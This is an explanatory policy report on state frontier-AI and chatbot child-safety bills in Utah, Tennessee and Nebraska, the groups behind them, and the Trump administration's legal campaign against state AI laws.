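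Drafters may have put child safety in the frontier bills to shelter them from a federal executive order. The order, which President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, opposed state AI laws but named child safety as an area where state rules might remain appropriate. The Nebraska bill, the earliest of the four with a known filing date, followed five weeks later. This explanation is inferred from the timing. Fiefia's announcement does not mention the order, and the public appeal of child safety would explain the pairing without it.

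If the aim was to shelter the bills under the order's exemption, they were badly designed for it. Bos argued that the exemption could not cover the catastrophic-risk duties, which have nothing to do with children. Bos thought even the chatbot rules were at risk, because they apply only to AI companies and the White House had since spoken of preserving "laws of general applicability", such as bans on child exploitation. NetChoice wanted the bill to fail, but its first argument is hard to answer, because adding a section on children to a bill does not turn the other sections into child-safety law.

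### The Secure AI Project and Encode AI

The two groups had worked together before. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organizations that champion it. The Assembly privacy committee's September 2025 analysis of SB 53 names three: the Secure AI Project, Encode AI (under its earlier name, Encode Justice), and Economic Security California Action.

Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. The Intelligence Horizon's podcast episode *What SB 53 Actually Does and What Comes Next in AI Policy* introduces another co-founder of the project, Thomas Woodside, as a lead advocate for SB 53. The Secure AI Project concentrates on severe harm from advanced AI. Encode AI, which Sneha Revanur founded in 2020 as a youth organization, works on a broader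 set of issues, including support for laws against deepfake pornography and opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

Most of what is known about the two groups' work on the combined bills comes from *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), an article in the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, that draws on lobbying and campaign-finance records. In Nebraska, both groups hired the same lobbying firm, Radcliffe, Gilbertson & Brady, within days of each other in early January 2026. Senators Storer and Bosn introduced LB 1083 on 15 January. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting staff time. The Examiner considers that a large sum for one state.

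In Utah, both groups registered lobbyists in the months before the bill. Encode AI also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's campaign in January, days before Fiefia introduced HB 286. It commissioned a poll and used the results in a mass texting campaign urging voters to press their representatives. In Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before the bill appeared, apparently through a shared firm. They also run an organization there called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promotes its own commissioned poll.

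HB 286 was almost certainly in draft before the donation arrived, because a thirteen-page bill takes longer than a few days to prepare. The donation looks bad, but it is better evidence that Encode AI already regarded Fiefia as an ally than that the money bought the bill.

The Examiner's larger claim is that outside groups with left-leaning money are dividing Republican states from a Republican president. The evidence about money is solid for Encode AI. Revanur said in 2023 that its main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the eBay founder and a liberal donor, and the Examiner found that liberal grantmakers still supported it in recent tax filings. The evidence is weaker for the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors, so the article relies on Moskovitz's donations to Democrats and the earlier jobs of the group's leaders. The group could settle the question by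 publishing a list of its donors.

The groups replied that they work with both parties. Adam Billen of Encode AI called it a nonpartisan nonprofit, and the Examiner notes that it has promoted Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, as well as the Democrat Pete Buttigieg. A spokesman for the Secure AI Project said that the public in every state where it works overwhelmingly supports guardrails on AI, which probably explains why so many legislators approach the group. If so, some of the bills began with a legislator contacting a lobbyist rather than the reverse, but the registrations don't show who made the first contact.

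### What the wording adds

Similar wording is fairly weak evidence of authorship, because anyone can copy a public law. The ten topics and the definition of catastrophic risk came from SB 53, and the Massachusetts bill has them too, so their presence in four states is not remarkable. The child-safety provisions are stronger evidence, because all four bills include covered chatbots, a threshold of a million users and a child protection plan in nearly the same words, and SB 53 has none of these.

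An unpublished text behind all of the bills explains their similarities better than copying from Nebraska's, the first to appear. Nebraska's bill appeared on 15 January, the Utah text is dated 19 January, and Legilist gives 22 January for Tennessee's. Those gaps are long enough for copying, but the Utah and Tennessee bills share features that Nebraska's lacks, such as separate plans for catastrophes and for children, and fines of $3 million for repeat violations.

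The slips in the drafting point the same way:

- The definition of child safety risk that misfires in Illinois and Tennessee works perfectly in Utah, where only frontier developers have child-safety duties. It looks like a leftover from a version that covered nobody else.
- The Illinois audit section refers to a company's "public safety plan", a term the bill never defines. Utah and Tennessee use that term for one of their two plans.
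- The Utah bill calls its first part "Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Child Protection" in the heading, but "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection" when it refers back to that part later. The second phrase is most of the short title that the Tennessee and Illinois bills share.

Legislative staff often make such slips, so any one of them could be an accident. Together they make it very likely that the bills share a source text, but they do not show who wrote it. The lobbying records connect the Secure AI Project and Encode AI to three of the four states, and Fiefia's announcement quotes both groups and credits "extensive input from AI experts and child safety groups". The Examiner's article includes no such records for Illinois. The most this evidence supports is that the two groups probably supplied the text, or helped to write it, in at least Utah, Nebraska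 and Tennessee.

A published model bill would settle who wrote the combined text, but neither group seems to have issued one. Other organizations have published models on children and AI alone. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) would place a duty of care on chatbot developers and operators and require independent safety testing, but it dates from July 2026, months after the combined bills. The *Model Legislation* from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, is stricter and would use age checks to keep minors off AI companions. The Cicero Institute's *Model State AI Innovation and Child Protection Act* (2025) also covers a second subject, but it pairs child protection with deregulation. In its findings, the institute complains of unnecessary barriers to AI development.

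### Anthropic's template

In July 2025, while SB 53 was moving through the California legislature, the frontier developer Anthropic published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), which proposed transparency rules that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. It lists principles and contains no statutory text. The largest developers would write and publish a "secure development framework", certify that they follow it, and publish a system card, a document on a model's testing and safeguards, with each release. Lying about compliance would be illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would apply. Anthropic suggested two example thresholds for coverage: annual revenue of about $100 million or annual spending of about $1 billion on research or capital projects.

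Much of this resembles SB 53, but that does not mean Anthropic was the source. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 seeks to carry out the recommendations of a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. That group published its final report in June 2025, a month before Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic's proposal also lacks the state laws' duty to report incidents. It has nothing on children, so the chatbot half of the combined bills did not come from it.

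Anthropic had an interest in these rules. As it noted, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar frameworks, so a law would add little burden for the leading companies while stopping any of them from abandoning the practice. The company later endorsed SB 53, praising the law for leaving developers free to choose their own methods and for sparing small companies. By June 2026 it considered its own 2025 template out of date. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency alone "is no longer sufficient" and calls for independent evaluation of models and a government power to block dangerous releases, neither of which is in any enacted state law. It also treats child safety as a separate subject that states should remain free to regulate.

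### The ALEC alternative

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) has circulated model bills among conservative legislators for decades and has a library of more than 1,000. Over 2,000 state legislators are members, and companies can also join. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026) offers seven model policies, none of which places duties on frontier developers.

ALEC's Right to Compute Act is the bill most at odds with a frontier law. It declares that people have a right to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes, and it requires the government to show that any restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC Action praised a similar New Hampshire bill for moving the burden of proof from citizens to the state. In a state with such an act, a developer could argue that a duty to publish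 safety plans fails the test, though legislators could respond by writing an exception into the frontier law. ALEC took the idea from a 2025 Montana law that, according to the Cato Institute, also requires those who use AI to control critical infrastructure to adopt a risk management policy.

Two more of the seven would punish the makers and distributors of sexual deepfakes, one of them specifically for images of children. Another would confirm that discrimination remains illegal when someone uses AI to commit it, and another would bar special taxes on AI. A resolution favors free markets and existing law. The Model State Artificial Intelligence Act would create an advisory office on AI, which could grant companies temporary relief from state rules while they test a product. ALEC modeled that office on one Utah set up in 2024. Fiefia's bill would have sent reports of critical safety incidents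 to the same Utah office.

Morabito, the toolkit's author, argues that states should punish harmful conduct instead of regulating the technology, and should not legislate on "hypothetical fears or science-fiction narratives". This works well for deepfakes, where the harm has a culprit and a victim, but less well for a catastrophe, because a law that applies only after the event cannot undo 50 deaths. The risks have also become less hypothetical since the toolkit appeared in February 2026. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

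ALEC added four more model technology policies at its 2026 annual meeting. One, on AI in mental health, would require transparency, set a liability standard and offer responsible developers a voluntary safe harbor. As ALEC describes them, none of the four covers frontier models or catastrophic risk. A conservative legislator who wants a frontier bill therefore has no ALEC text to start from, which may be one reason the draft that reached Republican sponsors in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee came from elsewhere.

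## What has the Trump administration done against state AI laws, and with what legal force?

By early December 2026 the Trump administration had not overridden any state frontier AI law, and no federal lawsuit against one was publicly known. Its campaign rests on Executive Order 14365, signed by President Trump on 11 December 2025, which has little legal force of its own. Since then the Justice Department has backed lawsuits against two other kinds of state AI law, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy that would treat some state laws as preempted by federal law. The threat to withhold broadband money may have had more effect, because it seems to have made some legislators more cautious.

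### Why the order cannot override state law

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials. As Bullock explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, an order can announce policy and direct agencies but generally cannot cancel state laws. Trump's order does not claim to cancel any. A state law loses its force if Congress passes a statute that preempts it, an agency issues a conflicting rule under a power Congress gave it, or a court finds that the law violates the Constitution.

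A developer that stopped publishing its safety framework because of the order would therefore still be breaking SB 53, and California could seek a fine.

### What the order told agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), opens with three complaints about state AI laws: fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for startups; some laws push companies to build ideological bias into their models, with Colorado's given as the example; and some regulate business outside the state's borders.

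The final text does not mention frontier laws. According to Bullock, a draft that leaked in November 2025 criticized SB 53 by name and dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation. Bullock thought removing this language lowered the chance of federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

| Section | Instruction | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
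| 3 | Attorney general sets up an AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Justice Department has joined one suit and supported another, neither over a frontier law |
| 4 | Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of a list since |
| 5(a) | Commerce Department denies some broadband money to states on the list | Notice due 11 March 2026 | Depends on the list |
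| 5(b) | All agencies consider attaching conditions to other grants | None | Unclear |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considers a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | Depends on the list |
| 7 | FTC explains when its law preempts state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, not final |
| 8 | White House advisers propose a preemption law to Congress | None | Recommendations published on 20 March |

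The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The Justice Department's main action so far is the Colorado case described below. In August 2026 it also supported xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a suit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give its view in a case.

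In November 2026 the Justice Department announced another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes the task force's job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which is different from suing states over their AI laws.

The broadband penalty and the FCC's deadline both depend on the Commerce Department's list. The order requires the department to identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs, and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. Of these, the disclosure category could include SB 53 and similar laws.

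MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported in the spring that the department had missed its deadline. The department appears not to have published the list since. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) described the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, and did not mention a list.

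### The broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD) in 2021 with $42.45 billion to expand fast internet access. The order targets "non-deployment" funds, which states planned to spend on something other than building networks. Bullock puts these at more than $21 billion. The order told the Commerce Department to issue a notice that states with onerous laws are ineligible for these funds, as far as federal law allows. It did not make those states ineligible itself, contrary to Broadband Breakfast's report. No list of such states exists.

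It is unclear whether the department could lawfully withhold the money. Congress set a formula for dividing it and did not authorize officials to hold it back over unrelated policies. The order's stated justification is that a patchwork of AI laws threatens broadband construction. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, since requiring an AI company to publish safety documents has little to do with laying cable. In a similar case, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the Department of Transportation could not make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement.

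But states would have a harder time challenging decisions about broadband funding. The BEAD statute exempts the program's decisions from the law that lets courts strike down arbitrary agency actions, and lets courts overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that exceeds its powers, but courts rarely accept that argument. Even a state that won might wait years for its money.

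The order's other target, federal grants more broadly, is larger and vaguer. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have some discretion over more than a quarter of it. The order asks agencies to determine whether they could require a state with an AI law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during a grant. This is the closest the order comes to suspending state law. If California signed such an agreement, SB 53 would remain on the books, but the state's attorney general could not enforce it until the grant ended. But the state would have to consent, and the agency would need legal authority to impose the condition.

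### What the exemptions cover

The order's exemptions limit only what the White House may ask Congress to preempt. They cover state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and how state governments buy and use AI, and the order leaves room for more. As Bullock points out, they do not restrict the task force or the funding provisions. A state that passed a combined bill would therefore have no protection under the order from a lawsuit or a loss of funds, even for the half about chatbots and children.

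Some conservative commentators expected agencies to leave child-safety laws alone anyway. Bullock doubted this would work as a general policy, because states could recast many laws the White House dislikes as child-safety laws. The Minnesota case also gives reason to doubt that expectation, since a ban on fake nude images protects children as well as adults.

### The suits against Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies that develop or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful outcomes that unintentionally put one group at a disadvantage. xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. It argued, among other things, that the law burdened interstate commerce,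 was vague and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April on equal protection grounds. It objected in its announcement that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. If a hiring tool recommends fewer women than men, for example, a company that fears a penalty may adjust the scores by sex until the gap closes, and the department regards that adjustment as itself discrimination. The department argued in its complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that the law "coerces deployers to engage in demographic-conscious use of AI".

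No judge ruled on this argument. xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case because legislators might soon replace the law. A magistrate judge agreed within days. Under the terms reported in Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, Colorado could not investigate or penalize violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court decided xAI's request for an injunction.

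Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. The law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required impact assessments and risk management policies, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Companies must instead tell people before using automated tools for important decisions and offer human review of bad outcomes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

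The lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite, but Colorado was already trying to change the law. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when legislators only delayed it. Polis then convened a working group to negotiate a new version, which was at work by October, two months before Trump's order. Polis, a Democrat, disliked the law enough to support federal preemption to get rid of it.

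The Colorado case is also a poor guide to how a challenge to a frontier law would turn out. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the bills modeled on them do not regulate how AI treats people of different races or sexes, so the department could not reuse its equal protection argument. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the department has had eleven months to develop a different argument against it.

### Conflict with federal law

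A federal statute can override a conflicting state law even if Congress never mentioned preemption. Courts ask whether a company can obey both laws, and whether the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Because there is no federal statute on frontier AI, the administration has to rely on older statutes.

The FTC has tried to use Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, against state AI laws. On 1 July 2026, nearly four months after the order's deadline, its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as one that "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output. Comments closed on 31 July, and Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as a proposal in late November.

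According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies have led consumers to believe, through advertising or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers that serve the user's purpose, so a company that secretly steers its system toward some other goal deceives its customers. Honest mistakes, such as a model inventing a fact, do not count as deception. A company can avoid liability by disclosing its goals, but the notice must be prominent and persistent, and a line in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC argues that obeying a state law is no excuse, and that federal law overrides a state law that requires the deception.

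The FTC thinks that even Colorado's new law may fail this test, because a developer that could be liable for a customer's discriminatory decisions might quietly change its model to reduce the risk.

Critics disputed both the FTC's authority and its account of deception. EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that an agency cannot preempt state law by issuing a policy statement, and that a company does not deceive anyone by following a consumer protection law. Bullock, writing before the proposal, found no case in which the FTC had used its power over deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Arnold & Porter notes that companies can often avoid a conflict by complying with a state law and telling users that they are doing so. The FTC could answer that laws like Colorado's still obstruct its work, because they push companies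 toward changes that are hard to disclose fully.

Other objections concern free speech. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that there is no neutral version of a chatbot for the FTC to protect, because developers make choices at every stage of training. They compare the proposal to a federal agency requiring newspapers to be accurate or carry a disclaimer. They also warn that a later commission could use the same power over what models tell users about vaccines or the climate. The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

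The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) agrees that Congress should replace the patchwork of state laws with a national framework, but opposes the plan as "algorithmic speech policing" by a federal agency.

The FTC's theory fits frontier laws badly. SB 53 lets a developer decide whether its model should refuse questions about making nerve agents, and requires it to publish how it reduces such risks. That is closer to the disclosure the FTC wants than to deception. A developer might run into trouble if its model secretly gave worse answers to some chemistry questions and the only notice was deep inside a long safety framework. But SB 53 would not have required the secrecy, so the developer could fix the problem with a clearer notice and the state law would stand.

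The FCC has an even weaker claim, because the Communications Act gives it authority over telecommunications services, and AI is not one. Bullock quotes Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption, who considers it "highly unlikely" that the FCC would succeed. The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to find new powers in old statutes. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, and agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide major questions.

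### Burden on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not unduly burden that trade even where Congress has passed no law on the matter, a doctrine known as the dormant commerce clause.

R Street makes a practical case for applying the dormant Commerce Clause to AI. It argues that companies generally cannot build fifty versions of the same model, so they follow the strictest large state, and California's rules can become national rules that voters in other states never chose. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz bases its legal argument on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court said that a law that treats local and out-of-state businesses alike is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The firm contends that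 laws such as the RAISE Act would do little to improve safety.

Bullock's reply relies mainly on *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, although most of the farms were in other states. The majority held that state laws generally survive unless they deliberately favor local businesses. Weighing costs against benefits is usually a job for legislators, though *Pike* seems to invite courts to do it. In *Pike*, the court struck down a rule that made growers pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and noted that the case did not involve safety.

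This reply is persuasive for the frontier laws passed so far. They apply the same thresholds to every developer, and California's law falls most heavily on companies based in California. The burden is also modest, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are similar enough that a developer can use largely the same framework for both, and a report that meets New York's deadline will also meet California's. The argument against these laws would become stronger if states adopted requirements that no single set of practices could satisfy, or if a state exempted its own companies.

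### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Compelled speech is the most serious of the three theories for frontier laws, because those laws mainly require developers to publish information. NetChoice raised this theory against Tennessee's bill.

The best reply is that governments routinely require companies to publish information. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have generally allowed rules that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. A release date or a report of stolen model weights easily fits that description. A developer's judgment about which capabilities are dangerous fits less well, but the state leaves that judgment to the company.

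xAI has also challenged a different California disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to Jenner & Block, a federal district court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The refusal is a mildly good sign for disclosure laws, but it is not a final ruling, and a safety framework asks for more opinion than a description of training data does.

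A Justice Department lawyer who argued that California may not require disclosure would also have to explain how SB 53 differs from the administration's own plans. The executive order asks the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC's proposal would pressure companies to display prominent notices about their models' goals. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF describe those notices as compelled speech.

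### The effect on state legislators

The administration did not stop states from passing AI laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Connecticut and Illinois enacted their laws in 2026. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that six months after the order, states were regulating AI more and more, although with narrower bills than before. Levy attributes the narrowing to governors who had vetoed or derailed broader bills they considered too hard on the industry, so the order may have contributed little to it.

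Virginia is the clearest reported case of deterrence. MultiState concluded that the threat to broadband funding influenced lawmakers there to hold back on AI legislation in 2026. Arnold & Porter's advisory on Colorado cites a February report by the broadcaster VPM that Virginia's legislature had put off most AI bills until 2027. The delay fits MultiState's explanation, since legislators expecting a list of penalized states within weeks had a reason to wait. But Virginia's previous governor had vetoed a major AI bill as burdensome in March 2025, before the order, so the legislature may have had other reasons for caution. None of the postponed bills is known to have been a frontier bill.

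The threat of losing broadband funds probably matters most in states that need the money. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued in 2025 that small conservative states with large rural populations need the funds, while California and New York can afford to refuse them. If they are right, the threat would have the least effect in the states that have already passed frontier laws and the most in the Republican states where sponsors were trying to pass them. The administration also pressed its Republican allies directly, including with a memo against Utah's bill and a White House review of Tennessee's.

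## What happened to the bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska?

All three bills failed in the spring of 2026, after White House officials had pressed legislators in each state. Utah's bill never reached a vote on the House floor. Tennessee's passed the House 94 to 0, but the Senate had already sent its own version back to a committee. Nebraska's cleared its committee without a dissenting vote, but the legislature dropped it in April before a floor debate. The White House rejected the Utah bill outright, while the Tennessee and Nebraska bills failed even after they were narrowed.

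### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia, a first-term representative and former Google employee, presented HB 286 to a House committee on 27 January 2026. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who campaigns for AI regulation, testified in favor. Fiefia told the committee that the bill would not micromanage algorithms but would ask companies to explain how they keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). The committee adopted a revised text and approved it 8 to 0, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026).

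The bill came up on the House floor on 5 February. Fiefia spoke about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. He told the House that the company had rushed out its chatbot to beat a competitor and had not followed its own safety protocols. The example was apt because the bill mainly sought to make companies publish such protocols and follow them. Majority Leader Casey Snider, a Republican, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it without losing its place on the calendar.

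A week later, the White House's Office of Intergovernmental Affairs, which deals with state and local governments, sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House. In the memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), dated 12 February, the office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The office gave no reasons and proposed no changes.

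UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) places the memo a few days before Snider's motion. The Utah Legislature's list of actions shows that the House circled the bill on 5 February, so the memo can't have caused the first delay, but private pressure could have. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the story on 15 February, cited a source who said that White House officials had spoken to Fiefia several times over the previous two weeks, since about the beginning of February, and urged him not to move the bill. According to the same source, one official said that nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy him.

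Utah's Republican leaders then gave several reasons for their reluctance. Senator Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when KUER asked (*Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand some of the administration's concerns because the bill involved telling the federal government what to do on national security. On 2 March he told the Deseret News that HB 286 would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids" and legislators needed more time to study it.

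Cullimore, who had sponsored most of Utah's earlier AI laws, objected that HB 286 would shape the technology itself, whereas the state's approach was to respond to particular uses of AI. Margaret Busse, who heads the state commerce department, made the same distinction between how companies deploy AI and how they develop it. Her department oversees the office that would have received the incident reports.

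The House returned HB 286 to its Rules Committee on 3 March. On 6 March, the last day of the session, the House struck the enacting clause, the words that give a bill legal effect, which formally ended the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, but it never left the House.

Supporters blamed the memo. Melissa McKay, a Utah child-safety advocate, told Axios that it had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). Her explanation seems right but incomplete. The 8 to 0 committee vote suggests the bill had a reasonable chance on the floor, and Schultz himself cited the administration's concerns. But Cullimore's objection did not depend on the White House, and he would have had a large say over the bill in the Senate.

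### The penalty figures

Both the January text of the bill and the committee's substitute, which the Utah Legislature's *H.B. 286* prints in full, allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Reports disagree about the maximum because the payments news site PYMNTS gave the first figure, while the Deseret News and KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* gave the second.

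KSL also described the fines as punishing violations that caused harm or broke ethical guardrails, but the substitute has no such condition. A large frontier developer that failed to publish its safety plan would have been liable even if its model had hurt nobody.

The Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the commerce department and the attorney general about $228,000 a year. It assumed one first violation a year, which would bring in $1 million in fines and more than cover that cost. If companies had complied, the state would have had no fines to offset it. The legislature's analysts also expected a "medium increase in the regulatory burden" on Utah residents or businesses.

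### A narrower bill also fails

On the day of the memo, another House committee approved HB 438, Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots. It would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a person, banned content that encouraged self-harm, and required referrals to crisis services. The House leadership supported the bill, and Schultz said the House would "for sure" move forward with it while continuing to study HB 286.

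The House passed HB 438, a chatbot bill, by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February. The Senate rejected it by 12 votes to 15 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *H.B. 438* (2026); it needed 15 votes to pass. No memo against this bill has been found, and a White House official said in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the administration had never told a state it could not protect children. If that is accurate, Utah's senators rejected HB 438 without pressure from Washington, so HB 286 might have failed in the Senate even without the memo against it.

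### Governor Cox and Fiefia's campaign

Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, defended Utah's right to legislate but did not clearly endorse HB 286. Speaking in Washington a week after the memo, he said that regulation should be left to the states and that he would step in against companies selling "sexualized chatbots to kids". He treated model development differently, saying, "It's one thing if we're fighting China, and you're developing your model." His distinction is close to Cullimore's and supports the chatbot half of HB 286 much better than the frontier half.

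By September, Cox also wanted rules for developers, but he wanted them to come from Congress. KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety* reported that he had asked for guardrails on the development of advanced models. *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection* (Gehrke, 2026) reported that he had also asked for whistleblower protection and mandatory safety reports. HB 286 would have required both of frontier developers in Utah. Trump called concerns about AI a "HOAX" and said that the only safeguard needed was a president with a "high IQ".

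Fiefia then ran for the state Senate against a fellow Republican, Dan McCay, who had welcomed the bill's defeat. AP's *Trump Wants to Stop States from Regulating AI* (2026) reports that he opened a meeting of party activists in April by talking about AI, before water shortages and illegal immigration. He beat McCay decisively in the June primary. KSL's *From Tonga to Utah's Capitol* (2026) reported that he led the Democrat, Dane Anderson, by about 55% to 45% in the unofficial count of the November election.

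His victory shows that a Republican in a conservative state can win a primary after defying the White House on AI, but voters may have chosen him for other reasons, since he also campaigned on the cost of living, parental rights and growth. In 2027 he will sit in the chamber that rejected HB 438.

### Tennessee's HB 1898 and SB 2171

The Tennessee bill moved more slowly but got further. Senator Ken Yager and Representative Jason Zachary introduced it in January. On 23 March Bos sent NetChoice's letter of opposition to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and a week later a House committee approved the bill 11 to 0.

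The White House became involved by early April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 April that people familiar with the talks described White House contacts with Tennessee and Nebraska legislators as pressure to weaken or abandon their bills. A White House official said only that the administration was eager to work with partners on a national framework. The evidence is stronger for Tennessee, where Yager spoke on the record. At a committee hearing on 7 April, he said that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" and that a phone call that morning had led to an amendment deleting parts of it.

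A week later Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text before the Senate reflected its feedback. Doris had an interest in presenting the bill as acceptable to Republicans, but his account agrees with Yager's. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) lists the main changes, without being able to tell which came from the White House:

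- **Size thresholds.** The frontier duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates. A covered chatbot would need $25 million in annual revenue and at least one million monthly users.
- **Excluded products.** Chatbots in video games and customer-service bots would not count, and systems used in academic research would be exempt.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The definition would concentrate on extreme harms.
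- **Disclosure.** Companies would publish summaries of their safety practices and keep the full internal material to themselves.
- **Federal standard.** If Congress passed a comparable rule on incident reporting, state officials could accept compliance with it as compliance with Tennessee's.

At least one of these changes was probably not a concession, because SB 53 has a similar option for federal reporting rules. The exclusion of customer-service bots looks like a real cut, since the original definition could have covered a large retailer's bot. The narrower definition of catastrophic risk also looks like a real cut, because it could remove some dangers from a company's plan.

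It is unclear whether any duties on frontier developers survived. Yager told the committee that the bill "does not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer. Only chatbots." Citizen Portal's automated summary of a committee hearing also describes a bill limited to consumer chat services. But StateScoop still described duties on frontier developers in mid-April, and BillTrack50's summary of an amended Senate text also describes such duties and includes critical safety incidents. Most of these accounts would fit a bill that kept some duties for frontier developers that also ran a large chatbot. Otherwise, the published summaries may describe an earlier amendment. Yager's statement deserves the most weight because he was presenting his own bill to colleagues who had its text.

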